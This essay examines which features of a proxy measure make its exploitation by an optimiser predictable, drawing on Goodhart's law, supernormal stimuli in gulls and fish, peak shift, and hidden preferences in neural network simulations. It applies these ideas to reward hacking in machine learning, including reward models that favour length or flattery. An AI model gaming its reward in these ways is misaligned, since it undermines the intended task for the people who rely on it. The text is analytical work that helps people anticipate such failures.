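# Which features of a training proxy make its exploitation predictable in advance

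## Proxies, exploits and what it means to predict one

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare, and developers of machine-learning systems use a numerical reward as a proxy for the behaviour they want. A proxy can work well for years while people only observe it, but it tends to become less reliable once they reward it or select on it, because there are usually ways to raise the number without improving what it stands for. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in the context of British monetary policy in 1975. In machine learning, satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended result is usually called specification gaming, or reward hacking when the system learned from a reward signal.

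Such cases are common and well documented. It is much less clear whether someone who examined a proxy carefully beforehand could have predicted what would go wrong, and from which of its features.

### The parts of the problem

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sales department whose managers want revenue and reward staff for the number of telephone calls they make. Revenue is the target, which is what the designer of the scheme wants, and the number of calls is the proxy. The evaluator is whatever turns an outcome into a score, here the phone system that logs the calls. The optimiser is whatever searches for high scores, here the staff. If the staff cut their calls short to fit in more of them, and so lose sales that longer conversations would have won, they have found an exploit, which is an outcome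 that scores high on the proxy and low on the target.

Distinguishing the evaluator from the proxy helps because an exploit may depend on a scoring detail that nobody considered when choosing the measure. If the phone system logs every number dialled, a call to a disconnected line counts as much as a call to a customer.

The same parts exist in biology, though nobody designed them. The target is survival and reproduction, which natural selection favours. The proxy is a cue such as redness or sweetness, and the evaluator is the animal's response to it. The optimiser may be an experimenter who builds a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one. It may be a parasite lineage, in which the variants that best trigger a host's response leave the most descendants. It may be an industry, such as the one that produces aspartame, a sweetener that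 binds to the same taste receptor as sugar and is 200 times as sweet, by the figure that John and colleagues cite. Or it may be the animal itself, which keeps seeking a cue that is no longer a good guide because its surroundings have changed (an evolutionary trap).

This variety limits what we can learn about training from the biological cases, which are better evidence about evaluators than about optimisers. A training algorithm makes a very large number of attempts, receives a score for each, and keeps whatever raised the score. An experimenter tries a modest number of models, chosen on a hunch, and knows what the animal's response is for. The experiment can show that the evaluator has a weak spot, but it is poor evidence that a blind search would have found it. A parasite lineage is closer to training because its variation is blind, but the host evolves too, whereas a reward function usually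 stays fixed until a developer changes it. In an evolutionary trap there may be hardly any search, because it was the environment that changed.

### Five grades of forecast

"Could anyone have predicted it?" runs together several questions with different answers. In the sales department, a forecaster might try to predict any of these:

- existence: staff will find some way to raise the call count without raising revenue;
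- direction: calls will get shorter;
- form: staff will ring off when a customer asks a question that needs a long answer;
- onset: this will begin within a month of the first bonus;
- severity: revenue will fall by a tenth.

A correct forecast of an exploit's form implies that the exploit will exist, and usually implies its direction, but knowing that an exploit will exist, or its direction, is not enough to forecast its form. In an old and probably apocryphal anecdote, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced millions of flimsy ones, and when planners switched to rewarding weight, it made a single huge nail. Anyone who knew the system could have forecast gaming both times, but the direction reversed when the unit of measurement changed.

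A forecaster who can predict the direction of an exploit may still be unable to predict its form. Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, and the red comes from carotenoid pigments that biologists often regard as a reliable sign of quality. A forecaster might reasonably expect males to become redder without carrying more carotenoid. Some male fish do this by making a different class of pigment that is perhaps easier to produce. Some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look more colourful. Predicting these forms from the shared direction would require separate knowledge of fish chemistry and feather optics.

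Predicting when an exploit will begin is harder still. The Lincoln Electric company once paid its typists by the keystroke, and typists reportedly tapped one key repeatedly through the lunch hour. One could predict that trick from the pay rule alone, but not when a typist would first try it, which depends on who thinks of it and whether a supervisor is in the room. Mathematical results have a similar limit. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that a theorem about where optimisation ends up implies nothing about how fast it gets there, unless one adds assumptions about the path.

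Severity depends on things that may not be in the proxy at all. Neth's small model illustrates this. The target is the sum of two goods, x + y, say happiness and beauty. Finite resources limit the possible combinations to those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither good can go below zero. The proxy counts only x. Maximising it drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, so the target also ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if the starting point was x = 3 and y = 3, where the target was 6, but a small gain if it was x = 2 and y = 2, where the target was 4. The proxy and the end point are the same in both cases.

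The rat bounty in colonial Hanoi is a messier example. In 1902 French officials, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats and later for rat tails, at one cent each. Tails arrived by the thousand. Live rats without tails appeared in the streets, and some residents began to breed rats. When the officials cancelled the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the population surged. A forecaster who had foreseen the farms could still have missed the surge, because it depended on how the scheme ended.

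### What counts as a prediction

A statement about an exploit is a prediction only if it could turn out false and someone could have derived it from facts about the proxy and what the optimiser can do, before seeing the exploit. "Staff will sooner or later game the call count" barely qualifies, because it gives no date and almost any odd behaviour would confirm it.

Vagueness of this kind can itself be used to exploit a scoring rule, as Mihnea Moldoveanu describes in a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues. A firm pays an expert forecaster a fixed wage minus a fine, which is larger the lower the probability the expert gave to the event that occurred. If the two sides agree on the list of possible events, the expert does best by being honest. But the firm hired the expert partly to draw up that list, and the expert can word the events so broadly that one of them is nearly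 certain. The expert then pays almost no fine and gives the firm almost no information.

People most often neglect to check whether a feature is also common among proxies that nobody exploited. Suppose optimisers exploited 20 of 100 proxies, and 18 of those 20 share a feature. If 72 of the other 80 also have it, then optimisers exploited 18 of the 90 proxies with the feature. That is 20 per cent, the same as the rate for all proxies, so the feature has no predictive value. If only 8 of the other 80 have it, the rate among proxies with the feature is 18 in 26, or about 69 per cent, and the feature predicts exploitation well. The 20 exploited cases are the same in both situations, so studying them alone cannot show whether the feature is predictive.

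The hindsight problem arises mainly because people write down exploits that are funny or damaging and rarely write down the proxies that held. The main table in the article by John and colleagues lists two dozen examples, from monetary policy to embryo selection in plants, all of them failures. Such a list is a sensible way to show that a phenomenon is widespread, but it cannot show which proxies are at risk. Once people have seen an exploit, they can also nearly always find some feature of the proxy that accounts for it, and that feature then seems to have been obvious all along.

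Biology poses a further difficulty because nobody set the target, so an investigator cannot ask what it was meant to be. Jonathan Bartlett, commenting on John and colleagues, warns that without a clear method an investigator may assign purposes to a system ad hoc. He recommends a test from the philosophers Mossio and Bich, under which a process has a goal if the system must spend energy to reach it and reaching it helps keep the system going. David Haig adds that biologists recognise fitness only after the fact, and that past success is an imperfect guide to future success. An investigator who can choose the target after seeing the behaviour can classify almost any behaviour as an exploit or as legitimate.

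### The general claim and its critics

John and colleagues offer the broadest account of why proxies go wrong. They argue that when a "regulator" with a goal uses an imperfect proxy to reward or select "agents", this creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. The regulator may be a government, a market or a population of peahens. The agents need no intentions, since selection among passive variants has the same effect.

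The pressure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough for the proxy and the goal to have partly separate causes. Higher stakes make the pressure stronger. In such a system, some actions serve only the goal, some raise both, and some raise only the proxy. The regulator hopes to encourage actions that raise both, but the reward is the same for actions that raise only the proxy, and these are often easier. Agents gradually shift their effort towards them, sometimes away from useful work that the proxy doesn't measure.

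John and colleagues add that this pressure "does not guarantee failure" and that proxy failure is often only partial. A firm whose internal measures drift too far from profit will lose money, which gives its managers a reason to repair the measures. Some animal signals are physically linked to the quality they advertise, so a weak animal cannot fake them. Where only relative standing matters, the proxy may stay informative even if everyone inflates it together. John and colleagues also concede that their link between complexity and failure has yet to be rigorously tested, and that they do not know what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like.

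Several of the twenty commentaries dispute John and colleagues' examples or scope. Peter Nonacs, an evolutionary biologist, rejects two of their ecological cases. One is runaway sexual selection, in which peahens favour large tails that make peacocks less healthy. Nonacs replies that a peahen's evolutionary goal is grandchildren, and that sons with large tails provide them, so the tail is an accurate proxy. He seems to be right if the target is reproduction.

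The other case is the race of newborn marsupials to their mother's teats. In one observation, 18 newborn opossums competed for 13 teats, and John and colleagues suggest that infants overinvest in strong forearms to win the race. Nonacs replies that an infant gains nothing by winning a teat if it then dies before breeding, so selection should favour the balance that also suits the mother. This reply is less convincing, because an infant without a teat is certain to die, which could favour stronger forearms than is best for the brood as a whole. Which side is right depends on how well strong-armed infants survive later, and neither gives figures.

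Nonacs's preferred example is the warning coloration of dangerous species. Harmless species widely copy it, yet the signal rarely collapses, because a predator that wrongly ignores it may be seriously harmed. It is therefore easy to predict that the signal will be exploited, but a prediction that it will collapse would usually be wrong.

In another commentary, more useful for prediction, Keith Harris asks when a costly signal stays reliable. He compares three rates: how fast receivers change their preference, how fast signallers increase their investment, and how fast the cost of producing the signal falls. If the cost is nearly fixed and receivers adjust quickly, costly signals can remain stable. If the cost falls faster than investment rises, they eventually inflate, unless investment can grow only very slowly. A biologist could in principle measure those rates before any inflation occurred.

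Bruce Burns observes that mental shortcuts are proxies too. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which sometimes misleads them but does not get worse with use. Burns thinks this is because memory has no interests opposed to those of the person deciding. The first condition of John and colleagues could explain it equally well, since nothing rewards memory for making examples come easily. Jakob Kapeller and colleagues object that many proxies are bad even without feedback. Scientific publishers earn margins of 20 to 40 per cent, largely because researchers write and review for free, so profit was a poor measure of publishers' performance from the beginning. This is a reason to distinguish misleading proxies from exploited ones, since only exploitation requires an optimiser.

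Even if the general claim is entirely true, it is of little help in forecasting whether a particular proxy will be exploited. Nearly every proxy is imperfect, so the pressure to exploit it is nearly always present and cannot distinguish the proxies that fail from those that hold. We can attribute any failure to that pressure and any survival to some constraint, so the claim fits either outcome unless someone measures the constraints in advance. At most, it supports a forecast that an exploit will occur at some point, but not when or in what form.

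Imperfection alone also doesn't imply harm. In another of Neth's examples, the target is x + 2y, the two goods share a budget of 5, and the proxy counts only y. An optimiser that pushes the proxy to the limit will spend nothing on x, although x has real value. This is still the best possible result for the target, because a unit of y costs the same as a unit of x and is worth twice as much. To know this, one needs to know the relative worth and cost of what the proxy leaves out, not just that it leaves something out.

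## Responses that keep rising beyond the natural range

Proxies differ in how the evaluator responds to cases more extreme than any that shaped it, and this difference may help forecasters predict exploitation. For example, a bird whose ancestors sat on eggs 6 to 8 centimetres long may prefer the longer of any two eggs in that range. Beyond 8 centimetres, its preference for longer eggs may level off, reverse or continue. If it continues, the response is open-ended, meaning that the score keeps rising with some quantity beyond the range that shaped the evaluator.

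If a proxy's score keeps rising with some quantity beyond its natural range, and an optimiser can increase that quantity, the exploit will contain more of it than natural cases do. A forecaster can therefore predict the direction of the exploit and something of its form, but not when it will begin. Predicting its severity also requires knowing how much the extra quantity harms the target.

Biologists studying animal behaviour found such responses early. In 1942 Niko Tinbergen presented male grayling butterflies with dummy females in different shades of grey, and the darker the dummy, the more often the males pursued it. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, compare this with work on herring gulls by Baerends and Drent (1982), who placed two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which the gull chose. The gulls consistently chose the lighter of two greys, although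 they did not reliably prefer a white egg to darker ones. Gulls also tend to choose oversized eggs, and some small songbirds will try to sit on a dummy so large that they keep sliding off it.

Some small cichlid fish live in empty snail shells, and *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes their choices among printed replicas. The most common preference curve was open-ended, meaning that preference kept rising across the tested range, up to replicas with features three standard deviations above the population mean. Nothing in nature exploits this preference. Shells that extreme are hard to find, and the fish choose among the shells of dead snails, so no snail lineage gains by growing the kind they like. An open-ended response makes an evaluator vulnerable, but it leads to an exploit only if some optimiser can reach those extremes and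 benefits from doing so.

### The gull chick and the red rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly modified, and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin, red knitting needle with three white rings near its pointed tip, which is now a well-known example of a supernormal stimulus.

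Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the effect statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did so in a closely related species. In one series, 31 incubator-hatched chicks, about a day old on average, saw the rod, a card model of an adult head in profile, and a model of the head from below. The view from below was there to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's own explanation, which was that the rod looks like a parent's bill to a chick crouching underneath. It drew 16.2 pecks in 30 seconds, slightly fewer than the profile, so the explanation found little support. Two further series also compared the rod with the ordinary profile:

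| Series | Chicks | Pecks at ordinary head (30 s) | Pecks at rod (30 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the head seen from below | 31 | 17.1 | 21.7 |
| With heads given one feature of the rod | 22 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| With heads given three features of the rod | 22 | 20.1 | 22.0 |

The rod's score hardly changed between series, while the ordinary head's score nearly doubled. The rod's advantage therefore ranged from about 100 per cent to 9 per cent, and the 9 per cent advantage was not statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that a run of very attractive models raises the general level of pecking, and that above some threshold chicks peck at almost everything as hard as they do at the rod. Someone who knew only that the rod scores higher than the head could not have predicted the size of the difference.

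The rod also shows that a stimulus can be supernormal without the response to it being open-ended. Ross-Smith tested seven rod diameters on 54 chicks. Pecks rose from 13.3 at 1 millimetre to 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12. Chicks strongly preferred a striped red strip to a plain one, by 13.6 pecks to 1.0 in one comparison, but they liked stripes of 2 to 3 millimetres best and showed no consistent preference for stripes along the whole length over just three stripes. A forecaster who expected the exploit to be more and wider stripes, because chicks like stripes, would have been right only up to a point.

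Another of Tinbergen's gull experiments tested the colour of the patch on the bill. In the original data, published in Dutch in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though textbooks often cite the experiment as showing that they prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed the result to a mistake in method, having presented the red-patched model more often than the others, and adjusted the figures. Carel ten Cate, who had the original summary of the data at Leiden, traced the later accounts in an essay (abstract reproduced in Machteld 2013). Over the years the publications departed further from the data, until they described an experiment that Tinbergen had never carried out, in which every model was presented equally often.

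Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran both versions. With replicas of the original models and the original unequal presentations, red was again not the favourite. With equal presentations, red ranked first and the other models kept their order. When chicks saw the red model more often, they had lost interest in it disproportionately. *Taking science on faith (2009)* quotes the headline in *Nature*, "Classical behavioural studies flawed". The headline is fair to the way Tinbergen reported the work but rather hard on his conclusion, since chicks do prefer red when they see every model equally often. The correction also doesn't affect the result for the rod, which came from a different experiment.

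The replication also has some bearing on forecasting. A chick's response to a stimulus declines as the stimulus becomes familiar, which limits how long anyone can exploit it. Most reward functions in machine learning, by contrast, give the same reward however many times a behavior is repeated.

### Peak shift

Exaggerated preferences are easier to trace in learned responses because an experimenter controls what shaped the evaluator. A pigeon rewarded for pecking at a light of one wavelength will also peck at similar wavelengths, but less as they differ more, so its responses form a bell-shaped curve around the rewarded wavelength. If pecking at a second, nearby wavelength then earns no reward, the pigeon learns to hold back, and this reluctance also spreads to similar wavelengths. The usual account is that the pigeon's behaviour reflects both tendencies together, which *Developmental Designs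 and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes as one positive and one negative bell curve.

Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and let the reluctance be half as strong as the attraction. The response is then

f(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x+1)²/2).

Attraction peaks at x = 0, so a small step to the right barely reduces it, while reluctance is still falling steeply there. The net response therefore rises as x moves away from the unrewarded stimulus. It stops rising where attraction and reluctance fall at the same rate, which happens when x = 0.5·(x+1)·exp(−x−0.5), or x ≈ 0.29.

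The animal therefore responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never met, but this peak response is only about 6 per cent stronger than its response to the rewarded stimulus (0.74 compared with 0.70). The response falls back to 0.70 by x = 0.6 and to 0.13 by x = 2. An optimiser free to choose any x would settle close to the rewarded stimulus.

Moving the unrewarded stimulus from −1 to −2 reduces the shift from 0.29 to about 0.11. Hanson found the same tendency in 1959 in pigeons rewarded for responding to a 550-nanometre light. Their peak response moved further from 550 nanometres when the unrewarded light was closer to it. The shift disappears if the unrewarded stimulus isn't on the same dimension as the rewarded one. Pigeons that learned to respond to a 1,000-hertz tone and not to silence responded most at about 1,000 hertz, because silence is no nearer to a lower tone than to a higher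 one. Forecasting the direction of the shift therefore requires knowing what the animal learned to avoid as well as what it learned to seek.

Zebra finches show how this could work outside the laboratory. They learn early in life to recognise the sexes from their parents' appearance. Males later prefer a beak colour shifted from their mother's, away from their father's. Someone could have predicted the direction of that shift from the parents' beak colours alone.

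The effect isn't always so clear. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, trained bumblebees on artificial flowers in two of six colours ranging from green to blue, with sugar water in one colour and plain water in the other. They then counted each bee's first 20 visits to a set of 24 flowers without sugar, four of each colour. The bees visited the new colour just beyond the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one, so the response curve leaned toward the new colour but its peak did not clearly move. The lean was even weaker in bees that had received a drop of strong sugar solution just before the test.

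### Intensity and rearrangement

Animals respond more and more strongly to louder sounds or brighter lights. Subtracting one bell curve from another can't produce a response that keeps rising, because both curves fall towards zero. Ghirlanda and Enquist argue that the rise begins in the sense organs. Each colour receptor in the eye responds most to a particular wavelength, so changing the wavelength excites some receptors more and others less, and total activity stays roughly the same. But a brighter light of the same colour excites all of them more.

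Their model describes a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two stimuli, a·b, is the sum over all receptors of the activation by a times the activation by b. If s⁺ is the rewarded stimulus and s⁻ the unrewarded one, the model ranks a new stimulus s by

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻.

Suppose a single receptor responds to loudness, with activation 0.4 for the rewarded sound and 0.2 for the unrewarded one. A sound with activation s then scores d(s) = 0.4s − 0.2s = 0.2s. The rewarded sound scores 0.08, a sound with activation 0.8 scores twice as much, and the score keeps rising with loudness until the receptor reaches its maximum response. If the quieter sound is rewarded instead, the sign changes and the model predicts the strongest response to the quietest sounds.

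Experiments with rats support this. Huff and colleagues (1975) trained two groups with noises of 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding one group for responding to the louder noise and the other for responding to the quieter. In both groups, the response rose from the unrewarded noise to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it. The response therefore rises away from whatever the evaluator learned to reject. Forecasting "more of the quantity" is slightly too simple, because that direction may be towards less of it.

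The broader evidence comes from *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), a review of how animals respond to familiar and new stimuli. It distinguishes intensity dimensions, which change the amount of stimulation, from rearrangement dimensions, which rearrange a constant amount. Along rearrangement dimensions, the response peaks close to familiar stimuli, and the peak is not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus. Gaussian curves describe these responses better than the exponential curves that others had often proposed. Along intensity dimensions, the response often rises without turning down, and some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one.

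The pattern holds for insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. It also holds for different senses, for activities as different as feeding and orientation, and for both inherited and learned responses. Ghirlanda and Enquist find no fundamental difference between peak shift, which psychologists study in learned behaviour, and supernormal stimulation, which ethologists study mostly in inherited behaviour.

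The review also covers dimensions on which exaggeration achieves little, so it is better evidence for a predictive feature than a collection of striking examples would be. An investigator can often check for this feature without running the experiment. Rotating a line, for instance, leaves the amount of light unchanged, so the response should peak near the familiar angle, and it does. The rule of thumb predicts this better than the overlap model, which Ghirlanda and Enquist admit has trouble with tilted lines because they all cross in the same small area. The check can mislead, however. A thicker rod excites more of a chick's retina than a thin one, so by this rule thickness is closer to intensity than to rearrangement, but pecking fell off above 4.5 millimetres.

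A developer can apply much the same test to a reward function before training starts by asking what happens to the score as each quantity grows. Many reward terms have no built-in upper limit, such as a reward for each metre travelled, point scored or object collected, and these resemble intensity dimensions. The developer can predict that training will favour more metres, points or objects, including ones that are no use to the designer. A penalty for deviating from a target speed resembles a rearrangement dimension, because the score falls on both sides of the target. Pushing the speed past the target gains nothing, so an exploit would have to come from elsewhere, such as the way the system measures speed.

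Whether a reward keeps rising also depends on all its terms together. If a robot is rewarded for its speed v and penalized 0.1v² for energy use, its total reward is v − 0.1v², which peaks at v = 5 even though the speed term alone has no upper limit. Other terms have a ceiling, such as the proportion of tests that a program passes. Once the program passes them all, its score can't rise further. The system may still reach that ceiling by an unintended route, but the shape of the response doesn't indicate which one.

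A learned reward model is harder to classify. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, which is a kind of discrimination training. Its last step is typically a weighted sum of internal features, which has the same form as the overlap formula and never turns down as a feature grows. But many networks first rescale those features to a roughly constant total size, which makes them more like a rearrangement dimension. In practice, developers can find out how a model behaves by giving it answers with increasing amounts of some quantity, such as length or flattery, and plotting the score well beyond the range of the training data.

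### Selection from one side

*A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) proposes that the familiar range is lopsided because selection has often acted from one side only. A bird that sits on undersized eggs is likely to waste its effort, so selection favours birds that discriminate against them. Eggs far above the normal size hardly ever occur, so a preference that keeps rising with egg size does the bird no harm.

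This is peak shift with natural selection in place of the trainer. Equal pressure from the other side would cancel the shift. In the worked example, adding a second unrewarded stimulus at +1, as strong as the one at −1, returns the peak to exactly 0. No supernormal stimulus remains, because any move from 0 away from one unrewarded stimulus is a move towards the other.

The cichlid study gives a similar explanation. A preference for exaggerated stimuli can evolve if, under natural conditions, slight exaggeration brings more benefit than excessive exaggeration does harm. The gull chicks' dislike of thick rods may reflect selection against pecking at objects that are too thin or too thick. Chicks would waste pecks on grass stems, which are thinner than a bill, and on their siblings, which are thicker. Comparing species whose nests contain different objects could test this guess.

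Staddon's argument is useful for forecasting because it shifts attention from the evaluator to the cases that shaped it, which people can often examine in advance. Suppose that the rejected answers in a reward model's training data are often too short and never too long. The model can learn from this data to penalise brevity but not padding, so one would forecast longer answers. Adding examples of padded answers that people rejected should help if the model can represent a score that peaks at some length. An evaluator that only multiplies length by a fixed weight can't, however many such examples it receives, because its score always changes linearly with length.

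To guard against hindsight, an investigator who uses the argument would have to record which extremes the animals encountered, and what harm these did them, before looking at the animals' preferences.

### Rejected exaggerations and combined features

An exaggerated feature that strengthens a response in one species can fail to do so in a close relative. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (Hailman, 1959) describes an experiment in which nine chicks saw model heads with different bills. A normal bill drew 26.8 pecks a minute, a long, thin one 20.7, and a very short one 10.0. Herring gull chicks had pecked more at a long, thin bill than at a normal one, so a forecast based on them would have been in the wrong direction for laughing gulls. With so few chicks, the difference between the long and normal bills was not statistically significant, but there was no sign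 of a supernormal effect.

Another of Hailman's models had a white piece of simulated food in its bill. It drew 1.9 pecks a minute, against 23.3 for the same head without food, even though chicks peck in order to be fed. The chicks often turned away and tried to hide. Black-headed gull chicks had pecked more when a model carried simulated food, but that food was red like the bill. The white object seems to have set off a fear response that overrode the pecking. A forecaster who has measured one response correctly can still be wrong about the behaviour if a separate response takes over.

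Responses are harder to predict when a stimulus differs from the natural one in several ways at once, because measuring one feature at a time may not be enough. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* states that if the effects of several key features add up, an object that combines them can draw a stronger response than almost anything in nature. Ross-Smith's second series tested this almost directly. The ordinary head drew 10.4 pecks. Adding white stripes raised the count by 6.7, making the bill red added 3.5, doubling its length added 0.6, and making it thin added 0.1. Adding these effects to the ordinary head's count gives about 21.4 pecks for a rod with all four features, and the rod drew 20.9. Someone could therefore have forecast both the form of the exploit and its strength from four separate measurements.

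The same figures predict badly in her third series. By simple addition, a long, thin, red bill without stripes should draw about 4 more pecks than an ordinary head. It drew 14.0, about 6 fewer than the ordinary head's 20.1. The chicks in that series pecked more vigorously at everything, and a ceiling on their pecking could explain why the extra features added nothing, but not why they reduced the response. Some of the features must interact. Simple addition appears to work for the rod only when one starts from the ordinary head, so the forecast is safest for the combination nearest to those already measured, and nothing keeps an optimiser near them.

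When several features change at once, the overlap model suggests exaggerating the whole difference between the rewarded and the unrewarded stimulus instead of each feature separately. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles on sand or gravel of a colour in between. If the nest's background is the unrewarded stimulus, an exaggerated egg should be lighter where the real egg is light and darker where it is dark. Koehler and Zagarus had already found in 1937 that the birds preferred white dummy eggs with black speckles. Ghirlanda and Enquist call their explanation provisional because the experimenters tried no other contrasts. They also make a testable prediction that a plover should prefer a plain egg close to the colour of the nest over a dark egg with light speckles.

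Strong contrast also attracts Arctic tern chicks. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red beak their parents have in the breeding season.

No gull has white stripes on its bill like those on the rod, though they might be expected to evolve if they make chicks beg harder. Such a marking can evolve, since the razorbill, a fairly close relative, has one. Ross-Smith suggests that harder pecking would waste a chick's energy and might distract it from the food. Ross-Smith also suggests that the red spot has a second function, which is to signal the adult's condition to a mate, because its pigment depends on that condition. A gull parent also gains nothing from extra pecks as such, since its own reproductive success depends on the chick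 surviving. A response that is easy to exploit can therefore go unexploited when the party best placed to exploit it shares the target that the response serves.

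## Sensitivities that nothing has yet tested

The white stripes on Tinbergen's red rod did more to make gull chicks peck than its colour, length or thinness, although no gull has stripes on its bill. A forecaster extrapolating from natural bills would have predicted a longer, redder bill and missed the stripes. The chicks' ancestors presumably never saw a striped bill, so natural selection could not have acted on their response to one.

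An exploit of this kind lies on a dimension where nothing has shaped the evaluator, so there is no known trend to extend. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* similarly distinguishes signals that are merely new, meaning they evolved recently, from novel signals, which depart abruptly from everything before them. A slightly longer tail would usually be new, while a sound that no ancestor made would be novel.

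Animals sometimes respond to a signal the first time they meet it, because they have a responsiveness that existed before the signal evolved. Biologists call this a receiver bias. It may come from the sense organs, the brain's processing or learning. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, suggest that receiver bias may be the appropriate null model of sexual selection, the explanation to assume until evidence favours another. They argue that a bias can start and drive the exaggeration of an ornament even if the preference never changes.

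### The argument for hidden preferences

In the early 1990s the biologists Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist argued that every receiver has biases of this kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Selection acts only on a receiver's responses to signals that it actually meets.
- Many different recognition mechanisms handle those signals equally well, so selection cannot choose between them.
- The same mechanisms respond differently to signals that no receiver has met.
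- There are vastly more of these unmet signals than familiar ones, so whichever mechanism a species has, some novel signal will draw a stronger response than any familiar one.

They called these untested responses hidden preferences, because nobody can observe them until someone produces the right signal.

For example, suppose a receiver scores a call on its familiar qualities and then adds w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₁₀y₁₀, where each y is 1 if the call contains a particular unfamiliar extra and 0 if it doesn't. Every y was 0 in every call in the species' past, so selection never acted on the weights. If each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that all ten are negative is 1 in 1,024, so there is about a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one extra would raise the score. But the highest-scoring call contains exactly those extras whose weights are positive, and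 the chance of guessing that combination is also 1 in 1,024.

The example makes two assumptions that favour novel signals. It puts no ceiling on the score, but a receiver that already responds fully to its own species' call can't respond more strongly to anything else. It also treats positive and negative weights as equally likely, but many animals are wary of anything unfamiliar, like the laughing gull chicks that hid from white food in a model's bill. It is therefore too strong to say that some novel signal always wins, but it seems reasonable to say that one usually does when the receiver has many untested sensitivities and room to respond more.

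### Simulated receivers

Enquist and Arak supported the argument with artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units joined by adjustable connections. India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes one simulation, which imitated a female bird judging males by their tails. The input represented a male with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. A procedure resembling natural selection adjusted the network.

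In a 1998 review of this line of work, the biologists John Endler and Alexandra Basolo concluded that a trained network also responds to signals it was not trained on if they stimulate the coding that evolved for the target. They also concluded that these hidden preferences can take any form and need not keep increasing with some quantity, and that two populations that evolve to recognise the same target can develop entirely different hidden preferences.

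In 1994, Enquist and Arak used another simulation to try to explain why so many animal patterns are symmetrical. They proposed that a symmetrical pattern is easier to recognise because it looks the same from several angles. Bullock and Cliff rebuilt the program for *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*. The program's artificial retina had seven by seven cells, each with a red, a green and a blue receptor. These 147 receptors fed 15 intermediate units, which fed a single yes-or-no output unit. The signal was a pattern of five by five coloured squares, and the network had to distinguish it from a white, a black and a random pattern. Each pattern appeared in nine positions and four orientations, giving 36 views.

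The program changed the network at random and kept any change that improved recognition. It then did the same to the signal, and went on alternating between the two. In 20 runs the signals became brighter and more symmetrical than random patterns, as Enquist and Arak had reported.

Bullock and Cliff suspected that the result depended on using four orientations exactly 90 degrees apart, whereas real animals see objects tilted at any angle. They reasoned that if a signal is easy to recognise because it looks the same in every view, the best signal should be a single solid colour. When they used 16 orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, the signals became much plainer. Even patterns that started out perfectly symmetrical lost their symmetrical structure. The supposed preference for symmetry was a preference for homogeneity, and the unnatural choice of angles had produced the elaborate symmetry.

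This correction is partly encouraging for a forecaster, because the plainness follows from the views the network had to handle, and Bullock and Cliff worked it out before they ran the program. The views don't determine the colour, though, and some signals changed from one bold colour, such as green, to another, such as blue, because of the connections the network happened to start with. Anyone predicting the colour would have had to test the particular network.

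The brightness may have come from the search rather than the receiver. In *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, a longer version of the paper, Bullock and Cliff (1996) point out that the program cut off any colour value that went beyond its limits. Values near the limits therefore changed less often, which could account for the pure, bright colours. Someone who had studied only the network would have missed this.

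Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford raised a broader objection in 1995. They doubted that such small networks recognise things as real animals do, and argued that the networks' response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal stimulation. They also thought the preference for symmetry might be an artefact of how Enquist and Arak set up the model. They accepted that more sophisticated networks can reproduce known properties of real vision, but thought models with few units could not justify claims about perception in general.

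Endler and Basolo replied that this criticism missed the point, because if even the simplest network develops preferences for completely new traits, a system with more dimensions and more complex connections should develop more of them. This seems a sound defence of the claim that hidden preferences exist, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about what they are, since a larger system also has more possible preferences to guess among.

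In *History influences signal recognition*, Phelps and Ryan (2000) gave several sets of networks different evolutionary histories, then let each set evolve to recognise the call of the túngara frog. Networks with different histories recognised the call equally well but responded differently to novel sounds, which directly supports two of Arak and Enquist's premises. The closer a network's history was to the one biologists had inferred for the species, the better its responses predicted those of female frogs.

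Arak and Enquist's argument supports predicting that some untested sensitivity exists, but gives almost no information about its form. Phelps and Ryan's result suggests that a forecaster can do better by knowing what the evaluator had to recognise in the past as well as what it recognises now.

### Studying the receiver first

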